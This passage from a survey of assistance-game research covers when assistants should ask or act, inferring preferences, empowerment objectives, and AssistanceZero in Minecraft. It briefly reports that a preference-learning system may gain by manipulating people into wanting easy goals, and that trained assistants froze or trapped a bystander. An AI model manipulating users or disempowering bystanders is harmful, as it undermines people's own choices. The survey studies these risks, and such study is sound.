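The two values in the last step are

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\left[R(b') - C(\text{correction})\right]$$

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{act}}(b')\right] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})$$

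where $C$ is the cost of a message. The expectation in $V^{\text{act}}$ counts as zero whenever the user accepts the response, and it disappears entirely if she cannot make corrections.

One question in the paper is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. Suppose REVOIR gives the older film a probability of 0.7 and can name only one actor. The right name is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and a question and its answer together cost 0.1. The options are then worth:

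| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Ask which film, then answer | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Answer now, no correction possible | 0.70 |
| Answer now, a correction costs 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97 |
| Answer now, a correction costs 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.85 |

Asking requires an answer from the user every time, while guessing requires a correction only in the 30% of cases where the guess is wrong. If answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.1, guessing is better as long as a correction lowers it by less than 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If a wrong action does lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a correction comes too late, so asking becomes more attractive.

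### Useful answers and informative answers

A common alternative is for the assistant to ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, and to stop once the remaining uncertainty is low enough. Researchers measure this reduction as *expected information gain*, the average fall in the entropy of the assistant's belief. But an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving what the assistant does.

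Suppose REVOIR is also unsure whether the user wants the actor's name for a quiz or out of curiosity, at even odds. Asking about the quiz would gain 1 bit of information, while asking which film she means would gain only 0.88 bits, because the odds there are already 70 to 30. An assistant that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the quiz, even though the answer wouldn't change the name it should give and so has a value of information of zero. Asking about the film raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 1, so its value of information is 0.3 before subtracting any penalty for asking.

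An assistant that updates its belief correctly and picks the best response never expects to do worse after hearing an answer, since it could always respond as it would have without the answer. A question is therefore worth asking unless the burden of asking it outweighs the expected benefit of the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that maximising information gain is a special case of their method, in which the log probability of the true intent replaces the reward for the task.

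### Tests with simulated users

In the first task, an assistant answered ambiguous factual questions. A language model played the user, and the same model, with different instructions, scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the assistant's first answer was final and when the user could correct it.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
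|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR with information gain as its reward | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Asking until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct, which prompts the model to write a thought before each action | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the other interactive methods asked about as many as they did without corrections, or more. The interactive methods' scores differed little, so for this model the main benefit was less work for the user. REVOIR's behaviour also depends on how many words the user doesn't mind reading and writing. When this number was lowest, corrections cut its questions from about two to one, but the total of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

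Letting a model reason longer did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked for very few clarifications at any level above "low", and its scores improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer without considering whether they need more information.

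Models can also avoid the choice by answering several versions of the question at once. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four productions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the interactive methods run on it. The scoring favoured such lists because it did not penalise length, but for a short factual question a list may well be better than asking. Covering several interpretations is harder when the assistant has to take a single action, such as cooking one breakfast.

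Breakfast was the second task. An assistant in a simulated kitchen had to prepare a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of her preferences that the meal satisfied, and every method used Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% | 37% | 2 |
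| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always asking | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 66% | 66% | 0 |

With examples of users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% figure, for new users, is fairer because the examples for known users included the preferences of the person REVOIR was serving.

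The rule for choosing between asking and acting explains only part of this gain. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead weighed complete lists of preferences against each other, without examples, it reached 33 to 36%, about the same as ReAct. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before cooking, so it could not begin with a safe step and ask later, as the pie-making robot did. It looks only one question ahead, so it may miss questions that are useful only in combination.

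Language models played the users in both tasks. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulated user in the factual task. REVOIR also kept most of its advantage when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." In a small check, nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. Real users may therefore make fewer corrections than the simulation suggests, which would strengthen the case for acting first, though some of them would be accepting answers to a question they hadn't meant to ask.

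## What the assistant must assume about the person

Laidlaw and colleagues note that the models of people in earlier work on assistance games can differ greatly from real behaviour. The usual models assume that the person chooses well apart from random mistakes, that her goal is among those the assistant considers, that she already knows what she wants, and that nobody else's wishes count. Each assumption can be wrong, so some researchers build assistants that don't infer a goal at all.

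### Telling preferences from mistakes

Suppose the person takes down the coffee tin every morning. At least three descriptions of her fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the assistant should brew |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | She takes the drink she likes more | Coffee |
| Tea | She takes the drink she likes less | Tea |
| Neither in particular | She takes the coffee tin whatever she wants | Either |

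Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. By watching her, the assistant can learn at most the policy $\pi = p(R)$. But for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the assistant knows what she would do in every possible situation.

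The Boltzmann formula gives a numerical example. Her choices depend on β multiplied by the value of each option, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing:

$$e^{\beta Q} = e^{(-\beta)(-Q)}$$

A coffee drinker with β = 0.1 takes down the coffee tin 73% of the time. So does a tea drinker with β = −0.1, who tends to pick the option she likes less. If the assistant starts by giving these two descriptions of a person equal probability, it will still do so after watching her for a thousand mornings. Predicting her behaviour more accurately can't help it tell which description is true, because both predict the same thing.

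Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant can't work out what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the person's behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner (how the person chooses) and the reward (what the person wants). Reversing the signs of both makes the program only slightly longer, so the explanation that a person wants coffee and chooses well is about as simple as the explanation that they want tea and choose badly. The explanation that the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed policy is among the simplest of all.

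A realistic description would probably be more complicated, since it has to state how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples.

One response is to make assumptions about how people choose. People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. Even a weak assumption can be enough. In the kitchen example, if β is positive, meaning that she tends to choose what is better for her, she probably wants coffee.

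The full Boltzmann formula assumes much more, because it treats her mistakes as independent of each other. Suppose she wants tea, but the coffee tin is in front of the tea and she grabs it half asleep every morning. After five mornings, an assistant that assumes β = 0.1 is 99% sure that she wants coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with the Boltzmann model and adjusting it to fit systematic errors.

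Another reply is to use other kinds of data. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds against four tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both explain the call.

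Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might tell these goals apart. With one goal, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while with the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the observer would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards or the chance of winning. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but the observer would have to assume that she acts sensibly in that situation. Asking her would likewise require assuming that she means what she says.

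The assistant's assumptions about the person matter even more if it can influence her. When people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a system that assumes they choose well will conclude that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a system may have a reason to manipulate people. If it assigns some probability to the idea that people's new behaviour reflects what they really want, it can raise its expected reward by making them pursue something easy to provide.

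### When the right goal is missing

Suppose the person wants hot chocolate, which is in a cupboard that only the assistant can reach, but the assistant considers only coffee and tea. Of the two tins in front of her, coffee is worth 6 to her and tea is worth 4. With β = 0.1, she takes the coffee on 55% of mornings. The assistant still believes that one drink is worth 10 to her and the other 0. If it starts at even odds, then after she has taken coffee $n_c$ times and tea $n_t$ times, its odds that she wants coffee are

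$$e^{\,n_c - n_t}$$

After the person chooses coffee 11 times and tea 9 times, the assistant is 88% sure that she wants coffee. After 55 coffees and 45 teas, it is more than 99.99% sure. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, so the assistant becomes nearly certain of the one that fits her choices slightly better, even if none fits well.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way to detect this. Their robot doesn't fix β in advance but estimates it together with the goal:

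$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(o \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

A coffee drinker who takes the coffee only 55% of the time would have a β of about 0.02, instead of 0.1. Assuming that the person prefers tea would explain those choices no better than assuming they choose at random. When β is low for every goal on the list, the robot has reason to suspect the right goal isn't on it. It can then stop and ask, or ignore a correction it doesn't understand.

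Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. After a computer-generated demonstration of staying close to the table, it identified the right goal with the highest available β. A real person's less precise demonstration led to the same goal with a lower β. The last demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a goal that was not on the list. The robot's belief then spread over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

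A low β can also mean that the person is careless, and the warning doesn't appear if a wrong goal explains her behaviour well. If hot chocolate is worth 20 to the person in the kitchen, coffee 10 and tea 0, she chooses between the two tins as a coffee drinker would. Bobu and colleagues point out that such false matches become more likely as the robot considers a richer set of goals, and that the robot would then need much more evidence to notice the problem.

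*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured how much less helpful an assistant can be when the person's goal is missing from the goals it considers. Four blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks while inferring where she wanted to go. When it considered two destinations, including hers, she always got there. When hers was missing, she got there in 55% of runs.

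Listing every square as a possible destination gave only 50%. The assistant failed when it was mistaken or unsure about her destination and moved a block onto it. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress.

An assistant can also add possible goals during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes "open-universe" assistance games, in which a language model updates a set of possible goals written in ordinary language. In three text-based tasks, this approach matched people's preferences better than methods that relied on the conversation alone. The right goal can still be missing if nothing in the conversation suggests it.

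### People who are still learning what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how to help a person who is still finding out what she likes. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option.
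2. The assistant chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option it chose and how good the result was. The assistant doesn't see the result.

Suppose each of four kinds of coffee beans makes a good cup with some fixed probability. If the person already knew which beans were best and suggested them most often, the assistant could brew her most frequent suggestion. Its expected total loss would then stay below a fixed limit, no matter how long they continued.

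If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. If the best beans make a bad first cup, she may stop suggesting them, and then the assistant will never brew them again. The assistant can avoid this by occasionally trying each kind of bean, less often over time, and otherwise brewing the beans she has suggested most often. In the long run it will almost always brew the best beans, as long as she most often suggests the ones that have done best so far.

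A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose she suggests the same beans again after a good cup and switches at random after a bad one, a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. Without help she never settles on the best beans, because she abandons them after every bad cup. But the assistant can tell from each suggestion whether the last cup was good or bad, so it can reconstruct every result she has seen and use the best known learning strategy on her behalf.

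Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They measured *regret*, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward of different learners:

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant knows how she learns | Assistant assumes she already knows what she likes |
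|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Upper-credible limit, a model of human learning | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling, which favours options likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, an assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked was worse than no assistant. The small loss for the near-optimal learner in the middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant could always match her unassisted result by following her suggestions. Across a wider set of learners, those whose early choices revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret when assisted (r = −0.82).

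Win-stay-lose-shift works well partly because the assistant can overrule a suggestion. When the person switches away from good beans, the assistant learns that the last cup was bad, and she doesn't have to drink a worse one. The strategy became less attractive when Chan and colleagues let the person's choices take effect directly. An assistant with the wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. The experiments used simple programs in place of people, so it remains unclear which model would suit a real learner.

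### Several people with different goals

When the assistant serves more than one person, the players no longer share a reward, and someone may gain by misleading the assistant. Suppose it makes one pot for a household of five, choosing the drink that the most people seem to want. Two people want coffee, two want tea, and the fifth wants hot chocolate, which she values at 10, with coffee at 8 and tea at 0. If she acts honestly, coffee and tea tie, and a coin toss between them gives her 4 on average, but if she pretends to want coffee, she gets 8.

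Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem from voting theory to show how hard this is to prevent. Suppose people care much less about the demonstrations than about what the assistant does afterwards. Then a deterministic rule can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if one person decides the outcome or there are just two possible outcomes.

People have less reason to pretend if they have to live with the choices they demonstrate. If the fifth person drinks whatever she takes down while the assistant is learning, each morning of pretending lowers her reward by 2. A long enough learning period makes honesty worthwhile, but the more pots the assistant brews afterwards, the longer that period has to be. Even honest choices mainly show what each person likes best, and to maximise their total reward the assistant also has to know how much they like it.

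### Increasing what the person can do

Instead of inferring a goal, an assistant can try to give the person more control over what happens. *Empowerment* is a measure of this control. For a person in state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is a sequence of her actions and $S'$ is the state that follows. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much her actions reveal about the outcome, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action reliably leads to a known outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. With ingredients for four drinks within reach, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she can make only coffee, she has none. A second tin of the same coffee adds nothing, because it doesn't lead to a new outcome.

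Du and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use the idea to assist real people. Their assistant chose actions that increased the person's empowerment, without regard to her destination. In the grid with four blocks, she always reached her destination but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred her goal from a short, correct list of possible goals.

They also tested a simplified version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft. The players landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained partly to increase empowerment, and 17% of the time with one trained without that goal. The empowering assistant had learned to keep the craft stable.

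*Effective empowerment* replaces the maximum in the formula with the actions the person tends to take. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) shows how to estimate it from experience in more complex tasks. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained this way scored 91 with a simulated partner, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred rewards.

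The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward, over a long enough horizon:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, so high empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward. The assistant doesn't need to infer her goal, but the proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

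### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to an assistant that suggests the next piece of code. Their method, Empower, trains it to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. It builds training examples as follows:

1. It takes an existing program and cuts it off at a random point.
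2. A language model estimates the probability of each following piece of text, given what comes before.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together and stops just before the product falls below a chosen limit.
4. It trains the assistant to suggest the text up to that point and then stop.

If the next four pieces have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.42. With a lower limit of 0.8 on the product, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and let the programmer choose the fourth.

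Eighteen people tried this assistant and a version of the same model that had no such training and could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
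| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. These figures imply that participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so they preferred the one that wrote less for them. These measures don't show whether participants wrote better programs with Empower. In simulations with a language model as the programmer, the share of problems solved was more than twice as high with one Empower-trained assistant as with the strongest alternative.

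The results are weaker evidence for empowerment as a general objective. Empower measures only how predictable the text is. Ellis and colleagues relate this predictability to empowerment through a rough upper bound on the effect of a single action. The benefit may come simply from the assistant stopping when it is unsure. Also, all the problems were programming-contest tasks, where a programmer makes different decisions than in a large software project.

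### When more options are the wrong help

People don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having one. A similar problem occurred in Lunar Lander when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight. The assistant kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

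An assistant that pursues only empowerment cannot learn that the person would rather give up some options, because empowerment is a fixed substitute for her reward. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In the grid, an assistant that had wrongly put a block on the person's destination could then switch to increasing her empowerment, and so move the block away.

Helping one person can also reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

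| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In one layout, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with its help. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already expected the bystander to move at random.

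In an assistance game with one user, harm to a bystander lowers the reward only if the user cares about it. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it about half the time and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

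## Computing and learning good assistance

Even with an accurate model of the person, a designer has to work out what the assistant should do. Treating the two players as one coordinator turns the game into a POMDP, but *value iteration*, the standard exact method for POMDPs, must compare a vast number of plans.

A plan specifies an action now and a way to continue after each thing the person might do. In the kitchen, one plan is to wait, then brew coffee if she takes down the coffee tin, brew tea if she takes down the tea tin, and go on waiting if she does nothing. Value iteration starts from the last step and works backwards. It builds each longer plan from an action and three shorter plans, one for each of the person's three actions. The coordinator also chooses a rule for the person at every step, so it has 27 options at a time where the assistant alone has three. The number of possible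 plans grows like this:

| Steps left | Plans that include rules for the person | Plans for the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 531,441 | 81 |
| 3 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,594,323 |

Value iteration discards plans that are never best, so the actual number of plans is lower, but it has to generate the candidates for each step before discarding any.

### Using what the person knows

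Malik and colleagues found a way to search only the plans for the assistant. While the algorithm examines a plan, it knows how the assistant would respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows her own goal. The algorithm can therefore calculate her best action for each goal, instead of trying every rule she might follow. With two steps left, the plan described above gives her these options:

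| What she does now | What the assistant does next | Value to a coffee drinker | Value to a tea drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes down the coffee tin | Brews coffee | 9 | 0 |
| Takes down the tea tin | Brews tea | 0 | 9 |
| Nothing | Waits | 0 | 0 |

A coffee drinker will take down the coffee tin and a tea drinker will take down the tea tin, so the plan is worth 9 whichever drink she wants. The other eight rules for the person would give a lower value with this plan, and the algorithm never has to evaluate them.

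In general, the method changes the *Bellman update*, the step that computes a plan's value from the values of the shorter plans inside it. Let σ be a plan that starts with the assistant's action $a^R$ and continues with the plan $\sigma(a^H)$ after the person does $a^H$. Its value to a person with goal θ is

$$V_\sigma(s;\theta) = \max_{a^H}\left[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s';\theta)\right]$$

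The algorithm averages this value over the assistant's belief about θ and picks the plan with the highest average. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal, because taking the maximum always keeps the person's best reply. The change cuts the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, which is 9 in the kitchen example and would be 59,049 with ten goals.

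They measured the effect on their cooking game, with two ingredients and a growing number of recipes:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

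The new update also handles people who make mistakes, whereas the coordinator's solution is optimal only if the person always picks her best action. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she chooses each one. These probabilities can follow the Boltzmann formula or any other rule based on what each action is worth to her, given the assistant's plan.

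For larger games, the same idea improves methods that sample possible futures instead of listing every plan. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, where the right recipe is worth 1, one such method earned 0.63 on average with the change and 0.43 without it. Games that meet the two conditions in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* need even less computation, because one round of reasoning about the other player is enough.

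### Learning to help build a house

The exact method keeps a separate value for every goal, so it fails when there are too many goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person sees the goal, which is shown as a transparent blueprint of a house. Both the person and the assistant can move around and place or break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 actions, though most actions are impossible at any given moment.

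The players gain a point for each change that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and lose one for each change that takes it further away. Some kinds of help, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and the test houses never appear in training.

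Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person and looked for the assistant's best response. They began with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that plays many games and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

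The scoring helps explain why. Placing a block raises the score on average only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong, and early in training the assistant's blocks are mostly wrong. If one in ten is right, placing a block scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while standing still scores 0. PPO therefore trains the assistant to stop building before it can recognise what the person wants. The reward is also noisy, because it includes points from the person's own blocks and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

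Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search has to know what each move leads to and how the game is scored. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor whether a block is right, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both. From the history of the game, the network produces:

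- a probability for each action that the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action that the person might take next

The network's predictions about the finished house replace a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals with only 11,000 numbers. They don't record which blocks tend to go together, but the network makes new predictions after every action, so when the person places one brick, the probability of brick can rise along the whole wall.

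To choose an action, AssistanceZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. Each simulation goes as follows.

1. The search picks an action for the assistant. It favours actions that have scored well so far, that the network rates as likely, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state of the grid and estimates the reward from the predicted house.
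4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that it has not simulated before. There it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. It averages the total into the scores of the assistant's actions along the way.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often. To estimate rewards, the search scores the person's simulated block with the predictions made after she places it. Her action is evidence about the goal, so a brick she places is probably right even if brick had seemed unlikely there. The assistant's own blocks are not evidence about the goal, so the search can score them with the earlier predictions.

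Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network. The network learns to match the actions the search preferred, the reward that followed, the person's actions and the blueprint. The assistant never sees the blueprint while it plays, but the training program can compare the network's predictions with it afterwards. AssistanceZero can therefore learn about the whole house from every game, even when the assistant stands still, which is where PPO gets stuck.

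Each assistant then played 1,000 games on new houses with a simulated person who imitated human players:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO was rewarded only for its own blocks and had extra training in placing the right ones. AssistanceZero did just as well without search, when the trained network chose actions directly, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage. Search helps by giving the network better actions to learn from during training. Memory was essential, since a version without it contributed nothing in a smaller test.

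### Choosing a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two were trained to earn as much reward as possible, and one of these was roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three were trained to imitate five people, using recordings of 18 games, half of which were played with a human helper. The other three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but favours actions to which the imitation model gives a high probability.

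The table compares the main models with real players. Prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions people took.

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
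| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models predict people's actions badly and build much faster than people do. The imitation model predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate over a game, so it falls behind human players. The piKL model predicts actions nearly as well and builds at a human pace.

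Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best overall. In this game, at least, making the usual assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational produces a less helpful assistant than using a model that starts from recordings of people.

When the piKL model played the person, an assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3% of the house and saved the person about four actions.

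The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 real players. Each player built one house five times, starting with a practice round alone. In the other four rounds, they built it once alone, once with the imitating assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, and once with an experienced human player who could not see the blueprint. The researchers balanced the order of these four rounds across players, because people get faster at a house they have built before. The players didn't know which helper they had.

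| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5, with 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Players needed significantly fewer block changes with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study is small, but an assistant that had trained only with a simulated person, based on recordings of five people, was useful to new people building new houses, which simulations cannot test.

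### Learning a convention together

AssistanceZero finds a good response to a fixed model of the person, but it does not guarantee how close the two players come to the best they could do together, especially if the person is also learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues at Berkeley published in July 2026, provides such a guarantee for a simpler game played for $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees her current goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward.

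The red and blue mugs show why learning can fail when both players learn at once. Suppose the person wants coffee every morning. She uses the red mug for coffee and the blue one for tea, but the assistant reads them the other way round, so she gets tea. If both players reverse their codes, she sets out the blue mug, the assistant reads blue as tea, and she gets tea again. This could go on forever, although each correction is reasonable. If she keeps her code and only the assistant changes, she gets coffee the next morning.

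Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into a general principle: the person should change her policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the players earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H,\pi^R) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t,\pi^R_t)$$

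Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, given the person's goal in that round. The best pair is judged in hindsight, once all the goals are known. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the players eventually earn at least a fraction α of the best pair's reward.

In their method, the person computes a policy for each player from the goals she has had so far, as if she controlled both, and then follows her own half. The assistant doesn't see this calculation. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each of her actions, which finds out by trial and error which response earns the most. The regret then has two main parts:

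- the regret that the computed pairs would have if the assistant followed its half exactly
- the assistant's *tracking regret*, which is what it loses while catching up with her changes

Tracking regret grows roughly like the square root of $T$ times the number of changes. The person's algorithm limits itself to about $\sqrt{T}$ changes, so the assistant loses about

$$\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$$

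The other part grows only like $T^{1/2}$, so the total grows like $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

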